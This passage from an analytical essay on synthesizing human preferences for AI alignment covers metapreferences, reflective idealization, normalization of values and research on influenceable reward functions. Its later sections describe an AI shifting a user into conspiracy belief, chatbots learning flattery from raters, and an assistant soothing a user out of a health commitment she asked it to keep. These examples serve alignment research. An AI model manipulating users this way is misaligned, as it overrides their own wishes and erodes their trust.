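Most people don't treat their own views about reflection as beyond criticism either. Suppose a woman believes she should keep only the values she can derive from general principles, but she can't find a principle that supports her special loyalty to her sister. She might give up the loyalty, but she might just as reasonably conclude that her method is flawed. If the AI had fixed the method at the start, it would have to ignore that conclusion.

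### Asking the improved person how to improve

The natural fix is to let her choose the method as she would if she were idealized. But the AI then needs a method for idealizing her, which is the problem it started with. It could try to avoid this circle by looking for *self-ratification*, meaning that a person who has gone through a procedure approves of that procedure.

Self-ratification is easy to produce. A cult that takes in lonely students and isolates them from their families can make them care about nothing except serving its leader. If asked afterwards whether the training was a good way to discover what matters, they will say it opened their eyes. A rival cult with the opposite doctrine can produce followers who say the same. In general, a procedure that gives someone new values also gives her a reason to be glad she went through it, because she now judges it by those values.

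The altruist's novel has the same effect without any coercion. If she reads it, she becomes an egoist who is glad she read it, and if she doesn't, she remains an altruist who is glad she didn't. She would endorse either choice on reflection afterwards, so the test can't settle whether she should read it.

The test does exclude some procedures. If the musician reflected for a month and concluded that month-long reflection can't be trusted, she would have a good reason to look for another method. But too many procedures pass, including some that have little connection to what the person cared about before.

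People who try to improve the procedure by adding checks have the opposite problem. They never finish, because they can always add another. Ten copies of the musician might think for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten would approve after a thousand years of their own thought. But there could also be a hundred copies, or another layer of checks on the checkers. In ordinary life we stop when we have to act, and accept that our answer may be wrong. But this procedure's output is supposed to define what is valuable for her, so if a longer procedure would have given a different output, it is hard to say why the shorter one should count.

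A more modest version proceeds in small steps, each of which the person approves before she takes it. The early steps are easy to approve. Someone who is cold, exhausted and late for a train should get warm, sleep and catch a later train before she decides about her career. Almost anyone would trust her rested self more to choose the next step. But even a small step can change the relative strength of a person's desires. A quiet month in the country gives the musician time to think, and it also takes her away from concert halls, where her wish to tour is strongest.

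### Why Armstrong doesn't aim for equilibrium

Many philosophers hope that steps of this kind lead to a *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person's principles, particular judgments and metapreferences no longer give them reason to revise any of the others. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he is wary of this goal because it is easy to reach with some very poor sets of preferences.

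The extreme case is someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. If every outcome has a utility of 5 for her, none of her preferences conflict, and she has no reason to want different ones. A man who cares only about the length of his hair is nearly as stable. The bacon lover, the smoker and the musician are further from equilibrium because they care about more things.

Moving towards equilibrium in small steps isn't safe either. Armstrong imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate, and who still wants this after each change. His compassion extends a little further each time, until he values insects as much as humans. Next he values rocks as much as humans, and then he removes the humans because they can damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but the original would be appalled by the last.

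Armstrong's remedy is for his compassionate man to keep asking what his present self would think good, as well as what his idealized self would. The man can't simply defer to his future selves, because he has too many possible ones. Armstrong says that under enough pressure there is a future version of him who is probably a Nazi, and others who are saints. He has to choose which of them to listen to using standards he holds at least partly now.

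But present standards can be too restrictive as well as too loose. Yudkowsky considers appointing a *Last Judge*, a person who would look at the extrapolated future and answer only yes or no. He then imagines showing Americans in 1800 the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. A judge from 1800 could have saved humanity from Armstrong's rocks, but might also have vetoed most of the moral progress of the next two centuries.

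### Terrible metapreferences and locked-in values

Armstrong disagreed with Wei Dai over terrible metapreferences partly because of his loyalty to people's starting points. His answer was to give first-order preferences more weight in such cases. That suits Huck, but applying it to Harriet would make her worse, because her metapreference is the decent one.

Dai's larger worry is that an AI might combine everyone's preferences into a permanent goal too early. Armstrong assumes that there is probably no single true morality, but Dai is unsure. If, for instance, only the total balance of pleasure over pain mattered, an AI that had already fixed its goal might devote only a small part of the universe's resources to improving that balance, which Dai would consider a terrible outcome. People with different metapreferences would also arrive at different final values, and if there is one true morality,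 they can't all be right.

Dai would therefore like people to learn how to reason about such questions before they fix the answers. The methods of mathematics and science were probably once just as confusing, and nearly everyone now agrees on them. Philosophers might come to agree on their methods too. If that doesn't happen in time, Dai thinks the world will need to coordinate so that competition between AI developers doesn't force anyone to lock in values early.

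Armstrong says he would defer to a moral theory if someone gave him compelling reasons for it, though he thinks this very unlikely. He could then build the theory into the synthesis, or tell people about it and let their preferences change. He expects such additions to move the result from one adequate outcome to another, so they don't worry him. Dai has reason to worry, because an outcome that seems adequate to everyone might still be a disaster according to the true moral theory.

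Dai believes that the philosopher William MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, and says that an AI could respect this metapreference only by learning to do philosophy. Armstrong suggests that the AI could simulate MacAskill until he found a good method, or look for a description of a method he would accept. But Armstrong expects his own system to produce a less satisfying result. MacAskill would see roughly why it had been built that way, but would find it patchy and not quite to his taste.

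Dai's argument is stronger here. If someone's most important metapreference is to keep thinking, an AI that gives him a finished utility function overrides that metapreference, however adequate the function is. Waiting doesn't remove the circle, because people would still have to judge whether a method was good by the standards they held when they found it. But waiting would give them time to notice mistakes, while a permanent goal would leave them unable to correct any.

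### If many roads led to the same place

The best reply to the circle is that the starting point may not matter. Perhaps the musician would reach the same conclusions whether she read the violinist or the mother first, and whether she debated with ten copies of herself or a hundred. If so, an AI would not need to pick the right idealization. Similarly, the choice of voting rule mattered in the election with 19 voters because each of the four rules chose a different winner, but it would not matter if every rule chose the same one.

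Jurjako doesn't assume that people with different desires and histories would agree if they were rational. Yudkowsky doesn't rely on convergence between methods either. He writes that different satisfactory starting methods might all lead to essentially the same endpoint, or to several, each best by its own standard. He accepts the second possibility ("okay. Whatever"), provided that the result is a nice place to live.

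Evidence of convergence would have to come from running several procedures on the same people. But agreement between the results isn't sufficient. Armstrong points out that if minds with very different preferences all end up in a similar place, the process has thrown away much of what made them different. A convincing test would therefore compare people as well as procedures:

| | Different people end up alike | Different people end up different |
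|---|---|---|
| **Procedures agree about each person** | Either people share deep values, or every procedure discards detail | The procedures are probably finding something in each person |
| **Procedures disagree** | The procedure determines the result, as in a cult | The result depends on both the person and the procedure |

The upper left cell is the hardest to interpret. To help interpret it, one could include people with strong but harmless passions, such as a man who has loved steam engines all his life. If every procedure left him indifferent to steam engines, and nobody could say what he had learned that changed his mind, it would be reasonable to suspect that the procedures themselves were weakening his preferences.

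Researchers could try this now on a small scale by giving people the same arguments and stories about a difficult choice, in random order, and questioning them again after several months. If the groups' answers became more similar, that would be modest evidence for convergence. If their answers still depended on what they had read last, as in the example of the two memoirs, more reflection of the same kind would be unlikely to help. Such experiments would provide little evidence about minds far larger than ours.

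The researchers would also have to decide which methods of reflection to include. Nobody expects a cult's training to lead people to the same preferences as a month of quiet reading, so any claim of convergence must leave some methods out. If the researchers drop each method that gives an unwelcome answer, the rest will agree only because of how they were selected. They would need to state their reasons for excluding methods before seeing the results, and people who disagreed with those reasons could fairly reject the conclusion.

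Partial convergence is much more likely than complete convergence, and it may be enough for some purposes. Hardly any plausible method of reflection would make the musician want to eat bricks or see her children suffer. An AI could treat such agreement as a firm prohibition, consistent with Yudkowsky's view that an AI should need less evidence to prevent things than to promote them. Her possible selves may also agree that she shouldn't be away for the whole year, or leave without telling the children when she'll be back, but still be evenly divided about whether she should go on tour this spring.

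## How much of the result comes from the designer's choices, and does it matter?

Suppose the promoter needs an answer about the spring tour by Friday, and the musician, who is still evenly divided, leaves the decision to her AI. The AI could score each option on each of her values, combine the scores and pick the best option. But to do this it needs settings that her metapreferences are unlikely to supply. One is the rule for when metapreferences take effect, and changing that rule was enough to reverse the verdict about bacon. Others are the scale on which the AI compares her values, whether it picks the option with the highest total or the one whose lowest score is highest, and how much it discounts her opinions about strange situations.

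### Putting two values on one scale

The musician has four options for the spring, which the AI has scored for her career and her family life:

| | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| A: the long tour | 10 | 0 |
| B: a few local concerts | 1 | 10 |
| C: staying at home without playing | 0 | 10 |
| D: an office job in another city | 0 | 0 |

She wants the two values to count equally, but that doesn't determine how many points of career success are worth one point of family life. The two columns come from separate questions, and doubling every score in one column would represent the same preferences about that value. To *normalize* the columns, the AI divides the scores in each by a measure of how much they vary.

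The simplest measure is the *range*, the gap between the best score and the worst, which is 10 for both values. Dividing by the range gives the tour 10/10 + 0/10 = 1.0 and the local concerts 1/10 + 10/10 = 1.1, so the AI turns the tour down. Another measure is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is about 4.21 for career and 5 for family. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the tour 10/4.21, or about 2.38, and the local concerts 1/4.21 + 10/5, or about 2.24, so the AI accepts the tour.

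The verdict changes because the career scores are bunched near zero apart from the tour, while the family scores are split evenly between the two extremes. That gives career the smaller standard deviation, and dividing by a smaller number makes it count for more. The range ignores everything between the best score and the worst. Other measures disagree in the same way:

| Each column divided by | Tour | Local concerts |
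|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | **1.10** |
| Best score minus average | 1.38 | **2.14** |
| Average score minus worst | **3.64** | 2.36 |
| Standard deviation | **2.38** | 2.24 |
| Average difference between two options | **2.58** | 2.26 |

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* gives some of these measures a meaning. For someone who cares only about her career, the range is how much career success she would give up to make all her decisions herself instead of having an enemy make them. The gap between the best score and the average is how much she would give up if the alternative were random decisions. Both comparisons are sensible, and nothing in the musician's preferences determines which one the AI should use.

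*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that the choice isn't arbitrary. It concerns a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but her problem has the same form. The paper holds that theories in which she has equal confidence should have equal influence on her decisions, and it uses examples to show that dividing by the range can violate this principle. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a version of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 percent to a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family with a lie. If we divide each theory's values by their range, the lie is as wrong on the second theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the first. Sophie therefore has to tell the truth, and would have to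 even if her confidence in the second theory were one in a hundred million.

The theory about lying gets this power because it sorts nearly all actions into two groups, as the musician's family scores do. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this advantage. The paper defines "equal say" precisely in two ways, and the standard deviation is the only measure it can derive from reasonable assumptions under both, so it tentatively favours that measure.

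Armstrong, who worked on these methods with the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, was less convinced. He thought none of them was clearly better in every way, and he was surprised that the range, which he calls the dumbest, had the best formal properties. One of these is that duplicating an option doesn't affect the range. Suppose a second promoter offers the musician an identical tour. The range stays the same, but the standard deviations become 4.75 and 4.90. Dividing by them now gives the tour 2.11 and the local concerts 2.25, so the AI chooses the local concerts just because the same tour was offered twice.

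Using the range also has a weakness, because an option she would never take can change the result. If we add a job abroad that would estrange her from her children, scored 0 for career and −10 for family, the range for family doubles, and the tour then beats the local concerts by 1.0 to 0.6.

The AI could avoid both problems by normalizing once, across all the decisions she might ever face, instead of separately for each one. The paper also recommends this because normalizing separately can create cycles. When there are only two options, dividing by the range makes the gap between them exactly 1 on every value, so with three equally weighted values, the option that is better on two of them wins. If three cities rank Paris, Rome, Oslo on one value, Rome, Oslo, Paris on another, and Oslo, Paris, Rome on the third, then the AI will prefer Paris to Rome, Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Paris. This would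 expose her to a money pump, even though the procedure was meant to make her consistent. But to normalize across all decisions, someone has to say how likely each was, and the paper concedes that people will often have little idea where an option falls among all possible ones.

In Armstrong's own version, the range runs from the worst to the best outcome that a person could bring about herself. A commenter objected that an AI would then ascribe different values to two people who differ only in ability. Suppose two women love opera equally and care equally about strangers' lives, but one could save ten people and the other, who runs a health ministry, could save a million. Dividing by the range gives each life a hundred thousand times less weight, relative to opera, for the minister than for the other woman. Armstrong also accepts that the result depends on when the calculation is done, since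 a person's options change. He would do it once and keep the answer, which the commenter thought the person would almost certainly come to regret.

### Sums, minimums and strange situations

The AI could judge each option by its lowest score instead of adding the scores. The tour, staying at home and the office job all score 0 on something, so the local concerts win because their lowest score is 1, for career. They win on every scale in the second table, since dividing a score of 0 leaves it at 0.

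The smooth minimum that Armstrong suggests for some preferences lies between a sum and an ordinary minimum, and somebody has to decide where. One common formula is

−(1/k) × ln(e^(−kx) + e^(−ky)),

where x and y are an option's two normalized scores. When k is close to zero, the formula ranks options almost as a sum does, and as k grows it approaches the ordinary minimum. With the standard deviation as the scale, the tour wins if k is 0.1 and the local concerts win if k is 0.5. The musician may know whether she would rather excel at one thing or do tolerably at two. She is unlikely to have a view about k.

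Armstrong proposes that the AI copy the exchange rates people actually use between their values, which he would prefer to fixing such formulas in advance. The AI would consider the musician in many situations, with each value satisfied to a different degree, and estimate what she would trade for what. She might miss three birthdays for a good tour after a year at home, but not even one after a year away. The AI would then fit a general formula to these rates, smoothing out noise and respecting any principles she wants to apply in every situation.

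Copying a person's own exchange rates is the best answer to the problem of scale when those rates are steady, because the numbers then come from her rather than from the designer. But a smoker who wants not to want cigarettes opposes the rate at which she trades health for them at eleven at night, so copying that rate would decide the conflict against her metapreference. People also have no practice at trading some things, so the AI would have to guess what rates they would give.

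Armstrong's 2019 agenda gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because familiar concepts may break down there. He points out that the person may feel quite certain about such a case, so the caution comes from the designer. Suppose a man's objection to anyone copying his mind has a weight of 0.9, and his wish to be in two places at once has a weight of 0.3. If the AI discounts the objection by half, it still outweighs the wish, 0.45 to 0.3. If the AI discounts it by three quarters, its weight falls to 0.225, and the AI copies his mind.

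### Armstrong's population ethics example

Armstrong shows how such choices accumulate by working through the views of someone who has never thought hard about population ethics, the study of how good it is to create more people. She leans vaguely towards total utilitarianism, likes equality, and remembers many good and bad societies from history, novels and films. Her one relevant metapreference is for simple theories.

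The AI predicts how she would respond to some well-known arguments. According to the *mere addition* argument, a world doesn't get worse if we add people whose lives are just worth living and harm nobody else. If we then share wellbeing equally and repeat the two steps, we reach the *repugnant conclusion*, that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. Armstrong supposes that she would accept the logic of mere addition but recoil from the conclusion.

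He then gives total utilitarianism some extra weight, because mere addition appeals to her liking for simplicity. Since the argument persuades total utilitarians and not egalitarians, the size of this bonus depends on how strongly she leans each way. Suppose her weights are 0.4 for total utilitarianism, 0.2 for equality, 0.5 for her remembered examples and 0.3 for simplicity. Two thirds of her theoretical leaning is towards total utilitarianism, so it gets two thirds of the 0.3 and rises to 0.6. The final utility function is

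0.6 × total wellbeing + 0.2 × equality + 0.5 × fit with her examples.

An AI that maximized this would accept a little more inequality for a large gain in total wellbeing. It would avoid worlds that did extremely well on one count and terribly on the others.

Armstrong openly acknowledges how much of this he decided himself. If he had tested the mere addition argument against her combined view instead of against each theory separately, it would have failed, because the added people are worse off than the rest and she dislikes inequality. Total utilitarianism's weight would then have stayed at 0.4, below that of her examples. He tested the argument against each theory because he thinks it sounds persuasive even to people who should reject it. He also chose arguments that philosophers happen to discuss. Other arguments, or the same ones in a different order, might have left her with different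 weights.

### Repairing a ranking with as few changes as possible

An AI that starts from rankings instead of scores doesn't need a common scale. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the pseudonymous researcher niplav draws a person's preferences as a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from each option to any that the person likes less. The preferences are consistent if the arrows form one complete ranking. They are inconsistent if the arrows run in a circle, or if an arrow is missing because the person has no preference between two options. This standard comes from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which preferences must satisfy to have a utility function that also covers gambles. niplav (2023) chose these axioms for convenience, without endorsing them as the ideal of rationality.

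The study compares two methods of repair. One finds every complete ranking that requires the fewest added or removed arrows. The other, HodgeRank, gives each option a number so that the differences between the numbers fit the arrows as closely as possible. For the woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the first method returns three rankings, each of which breaks the circle in a different place with the same number of changes. The second gives all three options the same number. Neither method gives her the reason she needed to break the circle at one point rather than another, because her arrows don't contain one.

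Ties of this kind are common. For the 33,554,432 possible graphs with five options, the first method finds an average of 9.4 equally close rankings, and it finds a single closest ranking for fewer than 10 percent of the graphs. If a person has no preferences among five options, all 120 possible rankings are equally close.

The study compares the methods on seven criteria. A method should be able to produce any consistent ranking, and should leave preferences alone if they are already consistent. It should run quickly and return one answer, or at least not too many. It should keep the consistent parts of a person's preferences, such as her ranking of fruits when only her ranking of food in general is confused. If she prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, that group should stay on top. The first method can be extremely slow and return far too many answers. HodgeRank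 is quick and gives one answer if ties are allowed. Neither always keeps the consistent parts. In samples of graphs with seven options, the first method kept them 93 percent of the time on average, and HodgeRank 83 percent.

A method that keeps every consistent part of a person's preferences in at least one of its rankings can need an unmanageable number of rankings. The proof stacks circles of three options so that the person prefers everything in a higher circle to everything in a lower one. Each of the largest consistent parts contains one of the three preferences in every circle, so n circles give 3ⁿ such parts. A complete ranking can agree with only two of the three preferences in a circle, so it can contain at most 2ⁿ of these parts. Keeping them all therefore takes at least (3/2)ⁿ rankings, which is 58 for ten circles and about 11 million for forty.

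A designer therefore has to choose between losing some of what was already consistent and returning a long list of rankings. niplav suggests treating those rankings as voters, which would require a voting rule. A commenter on an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, wants metapreferences to influence the repair, perhaps by penalizing the removal of an arrow more than the addition of one. If the woman with circular preferences cared least about her preference for C over A, that could break the tie. It is harder to derive a specific ratio from anyone's metapreferences, such as the commenter's example of removal being 1.5 times worse than addition.

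### Would every reasonable design avoid disaster?

Armstrong thinks the arbitrary choices in his procedure do little harm, because a person's strong preferences against terrible outcomes go into the synthesis too. If her wishes about autonomy, pain and personal growth together favoured killing everyone, her wish that nobody be killed would count against that outcome. A capable AI should also notice any failure obvious to us. For instance, it might consider ending all close relationships because they sometimes hurt, but it would know that hardly anyone wants total loneliness.

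In the musician's case, for example, the office job doesn't come first on any scale in the table, or when the minimum is used. The designer's choices affect only whether she tours or plays locally, and she could live with either.

Her strong preferences are less certain to survive every setting. Sophie presumably wants very much to save her family, yet using the range as the scale, which looks fair and simple, lets them die for a theory she almost entirely rejects. Discounting extreme situations could also weaken the wrong preferences, such as the preference against human extinction, which is as extreme as a situation can be. The agenda partly guards against this by counting unfamiliar extremes as slightly bad in themselves, but the designer must still choose how bad "slightly" is.

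Keeping even the weakest preferences, as Armstrong wants to, can also add risk. A commenter on the population ethics example imagines a thousand weak preferences, each meant to have a small maximum value. Because of a mistake in its definition, one of them reaches a million when the world is full of paperclips. A sum would then favour paperclips, however many other preferences opposed them. Armstrong agreed, and said that a smooth minimum would be better than a sum. In that case the choice between the two could decide whether humanity survives. So robustness needs testing, as does the hope that different ways of reflecting would lead a person to the same place. Armstrong suggests running the synthesis in complicated toy environments, and designers could vary the settings there to see whether any leads to disaster.

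Avoiding disaster may also be too modest an aim. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses an earlier argument that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, two designs that both avoid catastrophe could still differ enormously in how good their results are. The essay leaves open that people could reach a great future by aiming for it, just as engineers aiming at flight built aircraft even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. A designer who treats all adequate results as interchangeable isn't aiming for a great future.

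### No hidden preferences to miss

Anyone who fears choosing the wrong scale assumes that there is a right one. In the picture that Steiner calls "Absolute Goodhart", people have True Values, an AI learns something close to them, and its efforts push the world into exactly the states where what it learned differs from the True Values. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Steiner rejects this picture in *Goodhart* because humans are physical systems, and preferences are only part of how we describe those systems. One person can say that a reluctant addict wants heroin and another that he doesn't, even if they agree on every fact about his behaviour and his brain.

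If that is right, the musician has no hidden exchange rate between concerts and birthdays for the AI to get wrong. The AI has to model her as she wants to be modelled, which it learns by interacting with her. Steiner agrees with Armstrong that preferences are under-defined and that we can pick something that seems good to us, but cares less about building imperfect models with today's tools.

An AI can fail to do what people want even if there is no fact about what they want overall. The musician would object to the office job under any sensible description of her, even if nothing settles the choice between the tour and the local concerts. So it goes too far to reply that without a fact about what people want overall, there is no fact about whether an AI does what they want, and therefore no alignment problem. Steiner's argument removes the worry about missing a true answer, but not the arbitrariness,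 since several models of the musician may suit her equally well and lead to different plans for her spring.

Perhaps we should tolerate that. *Arguments for moral indefinability* finds work on decisions under moral uncertainty reasonable at its core, but says that parts of it, such as normalizing by variance, carry "almost no moral force". It sees little reason to care about those parts apart from an instinct that ethics should be definable. Most people seem to share this indifference. They call people tall without setting a minimum height, and they love their work and their children without working out how much of one they would trade for the other. A philosopher who demands an exact weight for each may be expressing a metapreference for precision that the musician has never had.

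This view takes people as they are, and it works well as long as nobody has to act on a borderline case. But the promoter wants an answer on Friday, so the AI has to do something, and if it refuses to choose a scale, she stays at home.

### Leaving the conflict open

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people often have to choose before they have resolved a conflict between their values, and that they can choose rationally without pretending they have resolved it. On his account, an option is admissible if it is best on at least one ranking that the person hasn't ruled out. These rankings include those given by the original values and by every weighted average of them.

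Let w be the weight on the musician's career and 1 − w the weight on her family. With the original scores, the tour gets 10w and the local concerts get 10 − 9w, so the tour is better if w is above 10/19, about 0.53, and the local concerts are better if it is below. Both are therefore admissible. With any positive weights, staying at home without playing is worse than the local concerts, and the office job comes last. Normalizing wouldn't change which options are admissible, because dividing a column by a number has the same effect as changing its weight, and the rule already considers every weight. Levi's approach therefore removes the choice of scale.

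It leaves some of the designer's other choices in place. Suppose she could also do a shorter tour, with 4 for career and 4 for family. This beats the long tour on family and the local concerts on career, but its weighted average is always 4, while the better of the other two always gets at least 5.26. Levi's rule therefore excludes the shorter tour, whereas a rule that picks the option with the highest minimum score would choose it. Someone who wants above all to avoid neglecting either value could fairly complain that Levi's rule is not neutral.

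Incomplete preferences of this kind are different from indifference. If she were indifferent between the tour and the local concerts, an extra £100 would be enough to make her tour. If it isn't enough, she doesn't regard them as equally good. The usual objection is that she may lose out over a series of choices. She could give up a tour that pays £20,000 for the local concerts, then give those up for the same tour at £19,000, and each swap would be permissible. But she can avoid the loss by remembering what she turned down and refusing anything worse, as most people would.

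An AI could adopt this approach by discarding the last two options and asking her about the first two. It would deliberately give up the completeness that a utility function requires. That seems right for decisions she can make herself, but she would still have to work out how to make them.

### Choosing who to be

People don't mind tossing a coin to choose between two cereals, but it would seem careless to choose between two lives that way. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when a person's reasons don't favour one option and the options aren't equally good either, she can commit herself to one of them, and her commitment gives her a new reason for it. The musician might decide to be someone who puts her children first while they are small. Unlike a coin toss, this decision would give her a reason to say no when another promoter calls in the autumn, a reason she lacked in the spring.

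The philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends this idea to idealization. Since a person's possible better-informed selves disagree, he concludes that they have authority over her only if she gives it to them, and that she has to create herself, often here and now, instead of forever trying to predict who she would become. Chang gives commitment a role when a person's other reasons don't settle a choice. Carlsmith gives it a larger role because he doubts that values exist independently of people's attitudes.

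Watson's complaint about decisive commitment applies here too, since the musician could have committed herself to touring just as easily. Chang and Carlsmith can accept this, because they claim only that commitment makes the result hers rather than the designer's, not that it reveals which option was better. But a commitment can be someone's own and still be bad, since a woman who loves nature could commit herself to blowing up power stations.

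The AI can't make the musician's commitment for her. If it accepts the tour because it divided by the standard deviation, she will be on the road in April with no more reason than before to think of herself as a touring musician. It can tell her that both options are reasonable and that her values don't settle the choice, and ask the promoter for another week. But people don't make such commitments to a value of k, or to a discount for opinions about conscious plants. If an AI needs these numbers, a designer will have to choose them, and should at least check whether other reasonable numbers would lead to something the musician would hate.

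## Can metapreferences guide an AI system that also changes what people want?

If the promoter gives the musician another week, she will probably spend part of it discussing the tour with her AI. The AI may bring up a glowing review of her last concert, or her daughter's first swimming race. By the following Friday she could be sure what she wants, and also sure that talking to the AI was a good way to find out. The AI would then have helped produce both her preference and the metapreference that someone might use to check whether the AI had influenced her fairly.

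Software already affects people's attitudes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomized study, from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being.

### Which version of the person keeps the score?

In the usual mathematical picture of AI training, a fixed rule gives each action a reward, and the AI learns to collect as much reward as it can. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule change. They write θ for a person's *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. An action a in a situation s can alter both the situation and the person, with probabilities

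P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a).

Telling the AI to maximize reward is then incomplete, because two versions of the same person may score the same action differently.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the theories at first and scores the first showing −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further showing +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that the AI plans three steps ahead:

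| Objective | Which Bob keeps the score | Total for three showings |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | −300 |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | −300 |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, counting only the next step | −100 |

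The first two objectives favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and both resemble common training methods. A recommender system that learns from clicks gets feedback from the user as she is when she clicks, which is close to real-time reward. Chatbots commonly learn from people who compare answers after reading them, which is closer to final reward. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why chatbots flatter people, since the person rating the answer has already read the flattery.

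Rewarding an assistant for a person's final satisfaction can also lead to trouble when the person ends up happy. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant was trained this way, its best plan may be to soothe her worries until she enjoys fast food without guilt. She would be truly satisfied, but with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

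The other three objectives leave Bob alone, but only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward would favour keeping him one, and changing him back if he stopped believing. Initial reward can also make someone miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Natural shifts avoids freezing Bob's first preferences, but under it the AI doesn't help him improve beyond what he would have become anyway. Myopic reward favours clickbait, which readers enjoy at first but later find disappointing.

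Someone could instead name one version of Bob as the right judge, which is how Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The choice of judge has to come from outside the model, because the same numbers would equally describe a recluse whose assistant nags him into joining a choir, and who hates the first rehearsal but loves the rest. Most people would be glad for him. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story about the same mathematics can make the same influence look desirable.

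### Why the safest rule tends to recommend doing nothing

One way to avoid choosing a judge is to give every version of the person a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the policy's expected total reward when version θ keeps the score. The AI looks for a policy that passes this test and that no other passing policy improves on for one version without making it worse for another.

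Showing Bob football results that both versions of him enjoy would pass. Showing him conspiracy theories fails because the original Bob objects. Doing nothing always passes, because an action only has to be at least as good as doing nothing. If Bob's two selves disagree about everything else the AI could do, no other option will pass. Carroll and colleagues say this result may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

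The rule also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more persuasive, because the AI must satisfy every version of the person that it could bring about. An assistant that could turn Alice into a vegan, a gourmet or a religious ascetic would have to order a lunch that all three versions of her would accept.

Metapreferences might seem to offer a way out, since Bob presumably has a view about whether to become a conspiracy theorist. The model has no direct place for it. Bob scores what the AI does, so his −100 could mean that he finds the theories boring or that he dreads coming to believe them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could also score the change from one cognitive state to another. Suppose the original Bob gives −1,000 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. On the real-time objective, showing him theories for n steps then scores

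−100 − 1,000 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 1,200.

This is positive from the thirteenth step on. Without the metapreference, it would have been positive from the third. Bob's metapreference adds only ten steps because he holds it only until the AI changes him, while the reward for having changed him continues afterward.

### Metapreferences as limits

Kanwal and Tran avoid that result by keeping metapreferences out of the sum. Their AI tries to increase a person's estimated well-being, but metapreferences determine which policies it may consider. If a metapreference rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the AI may not consider that policy, however much he would later enjoy being one.

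They use "meta-preference" for limits that a designer builds in on the person's behalf. They describe their five limits as "one possible set of constraints" and defend them with evidence about people in general. An individual user may not want all five, whereas the smoker's wish to lose her craving is her own.

The first limit is *inner coherence*. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Someone who takes on extra work to support his family, and then hardly sees them, has a goal that undermines the commitment it was meant to serve. If D measures how much a person's layers disagree at time t, a policy is admissible only if

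Σ γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε.

Here sₜ is the situation in which the person decides, a γ below 1 makes distant conflict count for less, and ε is the tolerance. One way to compute D is to count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders. The smoker's craving ranks smoking first, then gum, then going without. Her concern for health reverses that order, so the two layers differ on all three pairs.

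Kanwal and Tran describe ε as the amount of conflict the AI may induce, but their formula also counts existing conflict. Suppose the musician's layers disagree by 0.5 a day, ε is 10 for a 30-day month, and γ is 1. If the AI does nothing, her total is 15, so even doing nothing is inadmissible. The AI may only use policies that make her less torn, which could mean finding her concerts near home or getting her to care less about her children. Subtracting the conflict she would have had anyway would remove the pressure to change her, but it would still allow a policy that made her care less about something she loves.

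*Reflective endorsement* is supposed to catch such cases. If τ is the whole path that the person and the world have taken, and θ_T is the person's cognitive state at the end, then

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D is now her dissatisfaction when she looks back. It is high if she thinks some readily available change to the path would have been better. This limit does useful work. It protects readers who feel cheated by clickbait, and it would stop an AI from talking Derek into a life he hates.

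This limit doesn't protect Bob or Alice, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is grateful in hindsight and Alice enjoys her burgers. Like the graduates of a cult's training, they approve of the process that made them approve. The limit, like the final-reward objective, relies on the judgment of the person the AI has changed, so it is weakest when the AI has changed them most thoroughly. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. This would detect enthusiasm that fades within the period, but Bob's would last as long as the AI kept showing him theories.

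### Do the other limits repair this?

*Epistemic integrity* helps Bob by forbidding the AI from doing anything that is expected to increase the errors in any factual belief that shapes his preferences. The theories are false, so the AI may not teach them to him, even if he would be grateful.

Alice is less well protected. If she has slightly overestimated the danger of fast food, her assistant could reassure her using only accurate statistics, which would make her beliefs more accurate but weaken her resolve. Kanwal and Tran apply this limit only to factual error, not to moral disagreement, so it would also allow the novel that turns altruists into egoists without making any false statements.

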